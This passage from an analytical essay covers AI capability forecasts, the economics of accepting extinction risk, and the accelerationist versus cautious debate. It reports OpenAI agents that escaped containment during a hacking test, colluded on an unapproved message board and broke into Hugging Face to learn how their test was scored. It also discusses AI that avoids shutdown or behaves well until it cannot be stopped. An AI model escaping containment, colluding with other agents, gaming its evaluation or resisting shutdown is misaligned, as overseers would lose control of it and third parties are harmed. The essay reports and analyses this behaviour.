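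The two measures give very different figures for the same model, so a forecast of one can't be checked against a measurement of the other. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, its 50% horizon was two hours and 17 minutes, but its 80% horizon was only 25 minutes.

In a survey that opened on 20 April 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to predict the longest 80% horizon any model would reach by the end of the year. The best at the time was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. The institute reports that on 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a horizon of three hours and six minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That exceeded the public's median forecast and came within 20 minutes of the experts', with more than seven months of the year left.

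The headline figures in METR's November update are for 50% horizons, so they don't settle the question. But if the 80% horizon doubled only once between May and December, it would end the year at more than six hours, nearly twice what the experts expected. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found 50% horizons doubling about every 3.6 months, and METR says 50% and 80% horizons have followed very similar trends. The median expert also expected AI to take until 2030 to reach an 80% horizon of eight hours. If the horizon doubled every seven months, which is slower than the recent pace, it would reach eight hours in early 2027.

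In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the best model's 50% horizon would rise from about five hours to 24 hours by the end of the year. Weeks later, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for a newer model, and Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecasts already seemed much too conservative. By November, the best public model had reached 27 hours, according to Kinniment and colleagues. That is only slightly above her guess, and METR had moved to new and harder tasks, so it is too early to call her January forecast bad.

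The 95% confidence interval around the 12-hour estimate was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks that long. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that plausible errors in the human completion times could move every horizon up or down by a factor of 2.3, but changed the doubling time by less than 10%. So fast growth is better supported than any particular number of hours.

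Doublings of AI time horizons may not be equally difficult either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and found that those taking people two to 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Extending the horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. If anything, this makes the progress since 2025 more impressive.

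### Forecasts that were too high

Some people expected even faster progress. A curve published with *AI 2027* showed the 80% time horizon reaching four hours by the end of 2025. In *tdko's Shortform* (2025), a thread on the forum LessWrong, readers discussing GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes saw that the curve was probably wrong. Even Mythos was still below four hours in May 2026, so the forecast was at least four months early. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had thought a 50% horizon of eight hours by August 2025 was plausible, but the best model had reached only about a quarter of that.

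The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, later reviewed the same 2025 forecasts as Epoch AI and found that people had expected AI to become a more important issue to the public than it did. Its *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* adds that those who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later. Three of the group's staff finished in the top 41 of 413, but each overestimated progress on at least one test of programming or AI research.

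The 2025 forecasters predicted how AI models would do on tests of ability better than the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament did, perhaps because the 2025 group followed AI closely. They were also predicting only a year ahead, and models had already surprised people several times by then.

Naam (2026) raises a stronger objection to the claim that people underestimate AI. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he argues that forecasts based on METR's tests greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real work. He reconstructs an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best model in September 2026. Figures that OpenAI published about work inside the company imply that its models were reliable only on tasks of about 12 minutes, so the reconstructed horizon was 133 times as long.

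The ratio is probably exaggerated, because Naam calculated the 26.7 hours from a different index of AI ability. METR also finds that models do worse on messy tasks, and worse still when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic check. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six leading models tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the organization's standard for employees. So a person can underestimate how fast test scores will rise and still overestimate how soon AI will do most jobs. But customers spent nearly twice as much on AI in 2025 as forecasters expected, which is some evidence that forecasts of its practical use have been too low.

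### Harms compared with expectations

The most alarming incident so far is the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills and believed it had isolated them from each other. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them had been exchanging messages on an unapproved message board, and that about 700 took part in the attack. They seem to have attacked mainly to find out how the test was scored. By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026).

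The incident proved wrong anyone who thought that AI agents would stay where their developers put them, or would not work together against an outside target. How much it should change someone's estimate of the chance of catastrophe is less clear. Suppose someone puts that chance at 5% and thinks such an incident was three times as likely by now in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't. Their estimate should rise to about 14%. If they think it was only 1.2 times as likely, because badly supervised software often does unwanted things, their estimate should rise to about 6%. The damage was small, and OpenAI was asking the agents to hack at the time, but its failed attempt to contain them is still hard to dismiss.

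People using AI to attack computers have done more harm than rogue agents have. In late November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in such attacks since September (CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, 2026). Japan's privacy regulator received 830 breach reports in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring (Nippon.com's *Double Trouble*, 2026). October's daily rate was more than seven times the spring's, although nobody knows how many of the attacks involved AI.

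Forecasters partly missed this. Hacking was one of the abilities that grew faster in 2025 than the median forecast in the AI Futures Project's review, and more attacks followed in 2026. Here, underestimating speed does seem to have led forecasters to underestimate harm. But the British agency said that the attacks used familiar methods and that good security practice would have stopped nearly all of them, so the harm depended on the defenders as well as on the AI.

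Driverless cars have been safer than many people feared. In early 2025, the motoring organization AAA found that about six in ten American drivers were afraid to ride in one. Waymo's cars have since covered more than 270 million miles without a driver, and by the company's own analysis they were in 82% fewer crashes causing injury than comparable human drivers would have been (Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, 2026). Injuries are common enough that a difference this large is not chance, but deaths are too rare to support a similar conclusion. American drivers kill about 1.2 people per 100 million miles, so they would be expected to cause only about three deaths over the distance Waymo's cars have covered.

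Precaution may also partly explain Waymo's record. The company expanded slowly, and regulators have stepped in when its cars made mistakes. In November 2026, California barred them from freeways after several drove into a section closed for construction. A company that expanded faster under looser rules might have had a worse record with similar technology.

Other predicted harms have not occurred or have been smaller than expected. In 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news. It released the model nine months later, having seen no strong evidence of misuse. Before the 2024 elections, many commentators expected AI-generated fakes to mislead voters on a large scale. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 political uses of AI from that year and found that half were not meant to deceive anyone.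 In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later, hospitals still need radiologists, and many don't have enough.

Hinton's prediction was more wrong about radiologists' jobs than about the technology. AI became good at reading many kinds of scan, but radiologists also do other work, and hospitals and insurers change slowly. Fears about AI often combine a forecast of what it will be able to do with an assumption about how people will respond, and the assumption can be wrong even when the forecast is right.

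### From speed to danger

In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters predicted AI progress less accurately than the AI specialists and were also less worried. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38%, compared with 3% among the specialists. These results alone don't show that the superforecasters would have been more worried if they had understood AI better.

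The individual results neither support nor refute this. Accuracy was almost unrelated to beliefs about extinction, but many of the 38 questions were about subjects such as hydrogen, carbon capture and nuclear weapons, so a good score was not mainly a sign of insight into AI. Comparing extinction estimates with accuracy on the AI questions alone would be more useful, though the comparison would rest on only four related results.

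Underestimating the speed of AI progress also has a limited effect on estimates of catastrophe. One way to estimate the chance of a catastrophe from AGI is to multiply the chance that AGI arrives by the chance that it would then cause one. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel already gives an 80% chance to AGI arriving before 2100. If that expert became certain that AGI would arrive by then and changed nothing else, an overall estimate of 5% would rise only to 6.25%.

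Faster progress greatly increases the risk only if it makes AGI more dangerous when it arrives, most obviously by leaving less time to learn how to control it. Many of those who urge caution believe it does. Benchmark scores can't test that belief, because it concerns how quickly safeguards improve. The panel's members seem to treat the speed of progress and its danger as separate questions. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, superforecasters raised their expectations of AI's impact by more than any other group on the panel, and most of them still expected it to be good for the United States.

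## How much danger is it reasonable to accept for the benefits?

People who agree about AI's dangers and benefits can still disagree about whether to build it, as Anna and Ben did. Economists have tried to calculate the largest risk of extinction worth taking. Their answers range from almost zero to more than 90%, depending on a few assumptions about what makes life better.

### One gamble, three attitudes

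Suppose people can either keep the life they have or build a powerful AI. If they build it, everyone dies with probability *d*. Otherwise, everyone's consumption (the goods and services they use) rises by a factor *L*. To compare the two options, economists need a utility function, a formula for how good each level of consumption is. A common one is

u(c) = v + (c^(1−γ) − 1)/(1−γ), or u(c) = v + ln c when γ = 1.

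Here *c* is consumption, with today's level set to 1, and *v* is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Death has a utility of zero. Gamma (γ) measures risk aversion. When γ is high, getting richer soon stops adding much to utility, so people won't risk much for more wealth.

Building the AI is the better choice if (1 − d) × u(L) is greater than *v*, the utility of life today, so the largest acceptable risk is d* = 1 − v/u(L). The results below use *v* = 6.

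| Risk aversion | Largest acceptable risk if everyone becomes ten times as rich | Limit as wealth grows without end |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 1 | 28% | Any risk short of certain death |
| γ = 2 | 13% | 14.3% |
| γ = 3 | 7.6% | 7.7% |

These figures illustrate the arithmetic and are not advice about AI. Suppose two people expect AI to make everyone ten times as rich, but with a 10% chance that it kills everyone instead. The person with a gamma of 2 should go ahead, and the person with a gamma of 3 should refuse.

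With a gamma of 2, utility can't rise above 7, however rich people become. Life today has a utility of 6, so no gain in consumption can justify a risk above one in seven, or 14.3%. With a gamma of 1, utility has no upper limit, and a large enough gain in consumption would justify almost any risk.

"Risk aversion" is a slightly misleading name here, because a person may have a high gamma because they doubt that being ten times as rich would make their life much better, rather than because they are timid.

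### Growth against extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones applied this utility function to AI. He set *v* to 6 because American estimates of the value of a year of life are about $250,000, roughly six times the average person's yearly consumption.

Jones began with an AI that raises consumption by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. At first, a year of life is worth six times a year's consumption, so the 1% risk is equivalent to losing 6% of consumption, which is less than the 10% gain. As people become richer, their lives become more valuable relative to extra consumption. They should stop using the AI when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because the expected loss then equals the gain.

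With a gamma of 1, people should stop using the AI after 40 years. They would then be 55 times as rich, if they had survived a one-in-three chance of extinction. With a gamma of 2, they should stop after four and a half years, 57% richer, having taken a total risk of 4%. If the yearly risk were 2% instead of 1%, the cost would be 12% from the start, and they should never switch the AI on. Jones calls the two risk figures "completely made up", but they show that a small disagreement about the danger can matter as much as a large disagreement about how much risk to tolerate.

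He then considered a risk that people take only once, when they adopt AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and people live for 100 years on average. The table gives the largest risk worth taking in three scenarios.

| Risk aversion | AI raises growth to 10% a year | AI makes consumption infinite | AI raises growth to 10% and doubles lifespans |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1.01 | 35% | 93.4% | 57.2% |
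| γ = 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% |
| γ = 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

With a gamma of 2, even infinite consumption justifies a risk of only 7.1%, half the limit in the one-step example. The limit is lower because Jones allows for ordinary growth, and people who will become much richer anyway have less to gain from AI.

Jones points out that poorer people should be more willing to gamble than rich people, because extra consumption benefits them more. In the one-step example with a gamma of 2, someone with half the average consumption would accept a risk of about 26% to become ten times as rich, twice what the average person would accept. By this reasoning, the wealthy people who run AI companies should be more cautious than most, unless they hope to gain something other than consumption.

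### Longer lives

One such hope is a longer life. In Jones's model, doubling lifespans raises the acceptable risk from 4.9% to 29% when gamma is 2. Extra wealth matters less as people get richer, but extra years of life are the same kind of good that extinction would take away. Jones discounts later years, so a doubled lifespan is worth only about a third more than a normal one, but that gain alone is enough to justify a risk of about 25%.

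This result depends on AI being the only way to get the longer lives. If medicine could halve death rates without it, or if people could build a safer AI 20 years later, they would lose much less by refusing the risk today. Jones compares adopting AI with never adopting it, but says it may be better to wait until the risk is as low as possible.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, reached much higher figures by counting only years of life. He assumed that the average person alive today has 40 years left, and that superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. Building it then raises life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, where *x* is the risk of extinction. That is true for any risk below about 97%. If AI added only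 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. He assumes that most people value their thousandth year less than their fiftieth, and sets gamma, which measures how quickly extra years lose value, at 0.26, a typical figure in health economics. Someone with that gamma and 40 years left should accept a coin flip between dying now and living another 103 years. Many people would surely refuse, so his allowance may be too small when the alternative is immediate death.

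### What a year of delay costs

Bostrom also considered delaying superintelligence to give researchers time to make it safer. But about 170,000 people die every day, and a successful superintelligence might save many of those who would die during the delay.

In his basic timing model, the best time to launch superintelligence is when the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r), where m₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence, m₁ is the rate after it, and r is the rate at which research reduces the danger. If research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, people should launch once the risk is down to about 19%. If research halves the risk each year, they should wait until it is down to 3.4%. Starting from a 20% risk, the wait is about eight months in the first case and two and a half years in the second. Slow safety research therefore leads to an earlier and far more dangerous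 launch, because each year of waiting removes less risk.

Bostrom's model seems to overestimate how many people would die during a short delay. He converts 40 remaining years of life into a constant death rate of 2.5% a year, or 200 million deaths annually. The true figure is less than a third of that, because most people die old. With today's death rate of about 0.8%, the formula gives a launch risk of about 6% instead of 19%, and a wait of several years instead of eight months.

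In his more detailed models, the best course is to move quickly until very capable AI exists and then pause, usually for months or a few years. He argues that researchers could learn most during that pause because they could test the actual system. He also warns that a badly designed pause could push development into secret military projects or less cooperative countries, or become a permanent ban.

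### Paying for a smaller risk

Someone who would accept a 5% risk still has good reason to pay to reduce it. Jones's later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head.

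His main example assumes a 1% risk of extinction over ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade. Across many simulations with different assumptions, the best level of spending averaged above 8% of GDP. In some of them it was best to spend nothing, mainly because the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it. Nobody knows how much a given amount of spending would reduce the risk, so the exact percentages deserve little confidence. The case for spending at least 1% is stronger, because at least that much was best in most of the simulations.

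Jones reached these figures without giving any weight to future generations. Shulman and Thornley likewise argue that standard cost-benefit analysis justifies much more government spending on preventing catastrophes, including wars and pandemics. They think governments can't use the argument from future generations, because it would also justify extreme sacrifices by people alive now. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) found that a planner who cares about the distant future might give up a substantial share of consumption to avoid even an almost negligible risk of extinction.

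### Waiting to learn

Waiting can be worthwhile even if it doesn't make AI any safer, because people may find out how dangerous it is. In the one-step example with a gamma of 2, tenfold wealth and a 10% risk, building the AI immediately has an expected utility of 0.9 × 6.9, or 6.21, slightly better than the 6 of never building it. If a year of tests could show for certain whether this AI would kill everyone, people could build it only if it was safe, which would raise the expected utility to 6.81. This leaves out any harm from the delay, but that harm would have to be very large to cancel the gain.

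Real tests would be less reliable. Bostrom modelled tests that can usually identify a terrible system but can't reliably tell a 10% risk from a 20% one. Even these improved the expected outcome, because people could launch sooner after good results and later after bad ones. He adds that testing helps only if decision-makers are willing to act on the results. Houlden's extension of Jones's model (2024) also allows for a pause. After correcting a coding error in August 2025, he found that pausing was best in some cases.

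Companies also learn by building, for example when a larger AI model behaves unexpectedly. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) compared this with learning by waiting. Waiting delays the benefits, but building may be impossible to undo. In their model, a regulator oversees a company that knows things the regulator doesn't and may care too little about harm to others. They proved that the regulator gets the best guaranteed result from an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the company can scale up in each period and changes with the evidence. The model has only one company, so it leaves out the pressure from rivals that makes real companies reluctant to slow down.

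Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, represented that pressure indirectly as a limit on how long a company can delay. In his main scenario, a regulator caps the risk of catastrophe at close to 1% a month and allows at most a year's delay. A company can meet both limits only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as he assumes, and nobody has measured how productive it is. If a company spent all its computing power on safety first and then developed AI at the usual pace, total risk could fall to 8%, compared with 75% at full speed, but customers would lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services.

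The 75% is a judgment, not a measurement, because it comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. The monthly cap of 1% still allows a risk of about 11% over a year. Even Gan's 8% is above the acceptable risk in Jones's model when gamma is 2, unless AI also lengthens lives.

### People the calculations leave out

Bostrom deliberately counted only people who are already alive. If superintelligence really would end all deaths, 62 million of the eight billion people alive today would die during a year's delay. The delay would have to lower the chance of extinction by about 0.8 percentage points to save more lives than that. Häggström cites an earlier estimate by Bostrom that 10¹⁶ people could still live on Earth. If they all count equally, lowering the chance of extinction by one in 160 million would be enough to justify the year's delay.

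Häggström doesn't rely on this argument. He thinks it unnecessary to argue about people who might live a million years from now when AI could kill everyone alive today by 2030. He also doubts that anyone should multiply tiny probabilities by enormous numbers and simply act on the result.

Giving future generations more weight can either lower or raise the acceptable risk. In Jones's model with infinite consumption and a gamma of 2, it lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1%. But if AI also doubles lifespans, it raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because all later generations would live longer too. The 91% figure assumes that they would never live longer without this AI.

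In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a critic objected that Bostrom's ethical assumption decides the answer in advance. If only living people matter and only AI can save them from death, then obviously they should gamble a great deal on it. Bostrom replied that governments act more as if they cared only about existing citizens than as if they cared equally about everyone who might ever live. The response was that caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether humanity goes extinct. That seems right, and even a modest concern for humanity's survival would lower Bostrom's figures considerably.

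The surgery comparison is also weak because a patient chooses for himself. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström criticizes Bostrom for not mentioning consent and doubts that most people would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000. Medical ethics requires each patient's consent, but Häggström concedes that applying this rule to everyone on Earth would let any one person stop the project. He asks instead for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

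A majority vote would still expose many people to a risk they had refused. Bostrom notes that old, ill or poor people tend to gain from an early launch, while young and comfortable people lose less by waiting. Delay also harms people who never agreed to it, such as a dying patient who would gladly accept the risk. But most people think killing someone is worse than failing to save them, which gives more weight to the objections of those who refuse.

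### When nobody knows the odds

All these calculations need a probability of extinction, which is very uncertain. Suppose someone is 90% confident that the risk is 0.1%, but thinks there is a 10% chance that the pessimists are right and it is 50%. Their overall probability is 5.1%, which is above Jones's limit of 4.9% for faster growth with a gamma of 2. So a person can be fairly sure that AI is safe and still have reason to refuse the gamble.

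The standard method uses only this average, so it treats the 5% the same whether it comes from a century of accident records or from a guess. Many people think the source should matter. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described people who would rather bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than on one with an unknown mixture, whichever colour wins. Someone with the same preference would accept less estimated risk from AI than from a familiar technology.

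The precautionary principle is meant for such cases, but its versions lead to very different policies. Governments agreed to a weak version in the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which scientific uncertainty is no excuse for postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Few people reject this, partly because it leaves open how much precaution to take. Strong versions require precaution whenever an activity threatens serious harm, and they often put the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead. Häggström argues similarly that AI developers should have to show that the risk is small before they release a model.

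The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong version of the precautionary principle forbids every option. Building AI might kill everyone, but a pause might delay cures or lead to oppressive enforcement, so a rule against any action that might cause serious harm would forbid both. Sunstein thought the principle seems to give clear advice only because people notice some risks and overlook others. He accepted a narrower rule for catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate.

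The philosopher Stephen Gardiner defended such a rule in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006). He argued that people should choose the option with the least bad worst outcome, but only when they lack reliable probabilities, care relatively little about gains beyond what the safe option guarantees, and would risk unacceptable outcomes by choosing otherwise. He also limited the rule to realistic threats, so that people needn't guard against everything they can imagine.

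Whether AI meets Gardiner's conditions depends on much the same assumptions as the economists' models. No one has reliable probabilities of extinction. If AI mainly offers greater wealth, people with a high gamma care little about the gains, so under the rule they should refuse it. But the rule doesn't apply to someone who is dying and whom AI could cure, because that person cares very much about the gains.

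Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), answered Sunstein by requiring consistency, meaning that a version of the principle must not forbid a precaution it recommends. If a mere possibility of harm rules out both AI and a pause, people should demand stronger evidence of harm until the principle stops contradicting itself. They should then prefer whichever remaining precaution has the smallest drawbacks. The principle no longer forbids every option, but whether it supports a pause depends on whether there is better evidence for an AI catastrophe or for the harms of pausing.

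In 2004 the transhumanist philosopher Max More proposed a "proactionary principle" as an alternative to the precautionary principle. He argued that the freedom to innovate is so valuable that people who want to restrict a technology should have to justify the restriction. In his view, they must count the benefits it would prevent as well as the harms, and rely on science instead of popular fear. Some accelerationists now make similar arguments.

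More also wanted restrictions to be proportionate to the probability and size of the harm, so strong evidence that AI could cause extinction would justify strict limits under his principle too. He and supporters of strong precaution disagree most when the evidence is poor. More would let developers continue and correct their mistakes as they appear. That is reasonable for most technologies, but it assumes that people will survive the mistakes.

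## What do accelerationists and those who urge caution disagree about?

Accelerationists and those who urge caution mostly agree that AI could transform the world. They disagree about whether people could keep control of very capable AI, whether they would get a second chance if they lost it, and whether governments would make matters better or worse. These disagreements are largely factual, although some accelerationists also care less than most people about whether future minds are human.

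### The accelerationists' case

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, began in May 2022 with a tweet from an account called Beff Jezos. According to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, the account's owner admitted the announcement was partly a joke. Forbes later identified him as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google. The name mocks effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and has paid for much of the research on AI safety. Andreessen was among the investors who adopted the label.

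Verdon, writing as Jezos, and another pseudonymous writer based their argument for acceleration on physics (Jezos and bayeslord, 2022). Their *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* draws on Jeremy England's theory that matter supplied with energy tends to rearrange itself so that it captures and uses up more. In their view, life is one result of this tendency, intelligence helps living things find more energy, markets help whole societies find more still, and a civilization spread across the galaxy would use the most. They concluded that people should follow the "will of the universe" and speed up this process, which today means building AI.

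Accelerationists also argued, without relying on physics, that societies are too complicated for officials to understand and that information becomes distorted on its way up to them. They concluded that many competing companies would find good uses for a new technology sooner than a regulator could, and would adapt faster when circumstances changed.

In the best-known accelerationist text, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) argued that growth can come only from more people, more natural resources or better technology, and that only technology has no limit. He called AI a universal problem solver and wrote that slowing it down would lead to deaths it could have prevented, which he described as "a form of murder". That is overblown, but he has a serious point, because everyone notices the victims of an accident, while nobody can identify the people a delayed cure would have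 saved.

Fortune (2023) replied that hardly anyone wanted to slow AI in science and medicine, and asked about the lives that AI might end. Andreessen's firm evidently still stands by the manifesto, since on 1 January 2026 it reposted Horowitz and Andreessen's podcast about it, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* (2023). But not all accelerationists dismiss safety research. Bayeslord has said that e/acc supports work on making AI reliable but objects to people who want fear to guide technology.

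### The case for pausing or banning

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made the starkest case for caution in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Engineers make a modern AI by adjusting billions of numbers until its outputs score well, rather than by writing its behaviour line by line. Nobody can read the AI's goals in those numbers. Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to produce AI that pursues goals its makers never intended, much as evolution selected people for having descendants but produced people who use contraception. They argue that a system much cleverer than people could take whatever resources it needed for those goals, and that everyone would die as a side effect.

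They want a treaty that bans research towards superintelligence and puts large collections of AI chips under international supervision. As a last resort, countries would have to be willing to bomb a data centre that broke the rules, even if this risked a war. These demands follow if superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone, but they are much harder to accept for someone who puts P(doom) at 5%.

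In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until the public strongly supports it and there is broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and controllably. The signatories included Hinton and Bengio, but also Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, and Susan Rice, a former adviser to President Obama. A person could sign without thinking disaster likely, because the statement only puts the burden of proof on developers. It doesn't explain how anyone would enforce the ban.

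PauseAI, a campaign group that Joep Meindertsma founded in the Netherlands in 2023, wants a treaty to halt the training of the most powerful general AI systems until developers can make them safe and put them under democratic control. Moderates such as Amodei, who led the September 2026 call for a slowdown, would keep building, but more slowly. They think companies can learn to control AI while they develop it. Yudkowsky and Soares think this plan would lead to the same disaster somewhat later.

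### Does growth lead to good outcomes?

Verdon's thermodynamic argument is the weakest part of the accelerationist case. In a comment below *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, a reader imagined a doctor who won't treat a woman's cancer because the universe wants the nutrients in her body to feed younger living things. The doctor's reason is unpersuasive because, as David Hume pointed out, a description of what happens can't by itself establish what people ought to do. The philosopher Émile Torres makes the same objection in Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*, adding that England's theory is speculative and that England never applied it to economies.

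Even if people had a duty to follow thermodynamics, they wouldn't have to hurry. The laws of thermodynamics determine which way a process tends to go, but not how fast. For example, diamond tends to turn into graphite at room temperature and pressure, but nobody thinks people have a duty to speed that up. The argument also implies that an AI that killed everyone and covered the Earth with power stations would be a success, because it would use far more energy than people do.

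Jezos and bayeslord thought conscious minds would outcompete unconscious ones, so any civilization that replaced humanity would still contain beings whose lives mattered. They offered no evidence for this, and a conscious machine could kill people too. But they also wrote that e/acc has no particular allegiance to biological life. Human extinction is a smaller loss to someone who would be content with machine successors, and no evidence about AI could settle a disagreement about how bad that loss would be.

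Their argument about markets is better, but it has a similar gap. They cite the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that a population's average fitness rises faster when its members differ more in fitness. Suppose half of an industry's output comes from companies that grow by 20% a year and half from companies that don't grow. The industry grows by 10% in the first year and by 10.9% in the second, because the fast growers now have a larger share. The arithmetic is the same whether those companies grow by making better medicines or by saving money on waste disposal and poisoning a river. Competition favors companies that grow, but their growth benefits people only if customers and laws make them earn it in useful ways.

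Andreessen's appeal to history doesn't depend on physics or biology. Brennan points out in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* that for most of the past only about half of all children lived to 15, compared with 96% today. Much of that improvement came from technology and the wealth it created. Andreessen also cites the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that innovators keep only about 2% of the value their inventions create. The estimate is good evidence that the benefits spread widely, but it doesn't count harm to people who never bought the product.

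Most prominent people who urge caution accept this record. Yudkowsky wants humanity to settle other planets, and Bostrom has written for decades about the good technology could do. They think AI differs from vaccines and electric light because it could pursue its own goals.

### Would capable AI escape human control?

Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, sets out the basic case in three steps: it is possible to build a machine far better than people at the skills needed to take power, companies may do so fairly soon, and unless they make sure its goals match human ones, it may pursue different goals at people's expense.

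The last step relies on two ideas. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any goal is compatible with any level of intelligence, so greater intelligence wouldn't necessarily make a machine kinder. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that an AI with nearly any goal would have a reason to stay switched on and gain resources. A machine that understood this might behave well until people could no longer stop it. If it did, passing safety tests would prove little.

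Verdon has put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at "zero or near zero", according to Truthdig. Optimists on Lex Fridman's podcast argued, in Koçak and colleagues' summary, that evolution gave people drives to survive and dominate, whereas engineers design AI and needn't give it any. But instrumental convergence doesn't require such drives. An AI told to finish a year-long project has a reason to avoid being switched off before the year is over.

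That reply applies only to AI that pursues goals over a long period. Power is of little use to a system that answers one question and stops. Developers could have kept to such systems, but they now sell agents that work for hours or days because customers want them.

Another objection is that a truly intelligent machine would work out that killing people is wrong. Häggström replies that this confuses facts with values. A machine could understand human morality perfectly without being motivated by it, just as a person can understand the second law of thermodynamics without wanting more entropy.

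The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 supports part of the cautious case. The agents seem to have been trying mainly to find out how their test was scored. Knowing the scoring rules helps on almost any test, so finding them out is the kind of intermediate goal that instrumental convergence predicts. But looking for the scoring rules is very different from trying to take over the world.

### Can people correct their mistakes afterwards?

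Accelerationists say that people learn by doing. LeCun shares their optimism on this point. He expects, for example, that if an AI tries to manipulate someone, that person's own AI assistant will block it, much as a spam filter blocks unwanted email. He also expects breakthroughs to spread too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive advantage. Many accelerationists therefore want companies to publish powerful models, so that a thousand good AIs can stop a bad one.

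Truthdig likens this plan to the American gun lobby's claim that only a good guy with a gun stops a bad guy with a gun. The comparison is more mockery than argument, but the plan does have a weakness, because the good AIs must be independent of the bad one. In the Hugging Face attack, hundreds of OpenAI's agents cooperated instead of checking each other. Models from competing companies might behave differently, although many companies use similar training methods.

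Yampolskiy argues that no defence can be good enough. He compares permanent control of superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, because it would require the most complex software ever written to run for a century or more without a bug.

Yampolskiy is probably right that nobody can guarantee safety forever, but survival could still be likely. A constant 1% risk each year adds up to a 63% chance of disaster over a century, but if the risk starts at 1% and halves every year, the total never exceeds about 2%. The outcome therefore depends largely on whether safety improves faster than AI becomes more dangerous. Yampolskiy doubts that it will, because he expects AI to modify itself in ways that undo earlier guarantees.

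Yudkowsky and Soares doubt it for a different reason. Researchers can practise only on systems too weak to overpower them, but they will eventually have to rely on one that could. If strong systems behave differently, the practice may not have prepared anyone. LeCun answers that progress will be gradual, so each system will be only slightly stronger than the last one people learned to handle, though the pace of progress in 2026 has made this harder to believe.

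Too much caution can also do irreversible damage, because people can die from a mistaken ban before a government lifts it. Andreessen calls the failure to build more nuclear power perhaps the most catastrophic mistake in Western society in his lifetime. He wrongly claims that people invented the precautionary principle to stop nuclear power. It came from West German environmental policy of the early 1970s, which was mainly concerned with air pollution. But the deaths from coal after Germany closed its reactors support his broader point.

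### Would restraint hand the lead to China?

Andreessen writes that democracies with weak technology lose to autocratic rivals, which leaves everyone worse off. People who expect humans to lose control of AI answer that winning a race to build something uncontrollable benefits nobody. Each argument holds if its assumptions are true, and the two are compatible.

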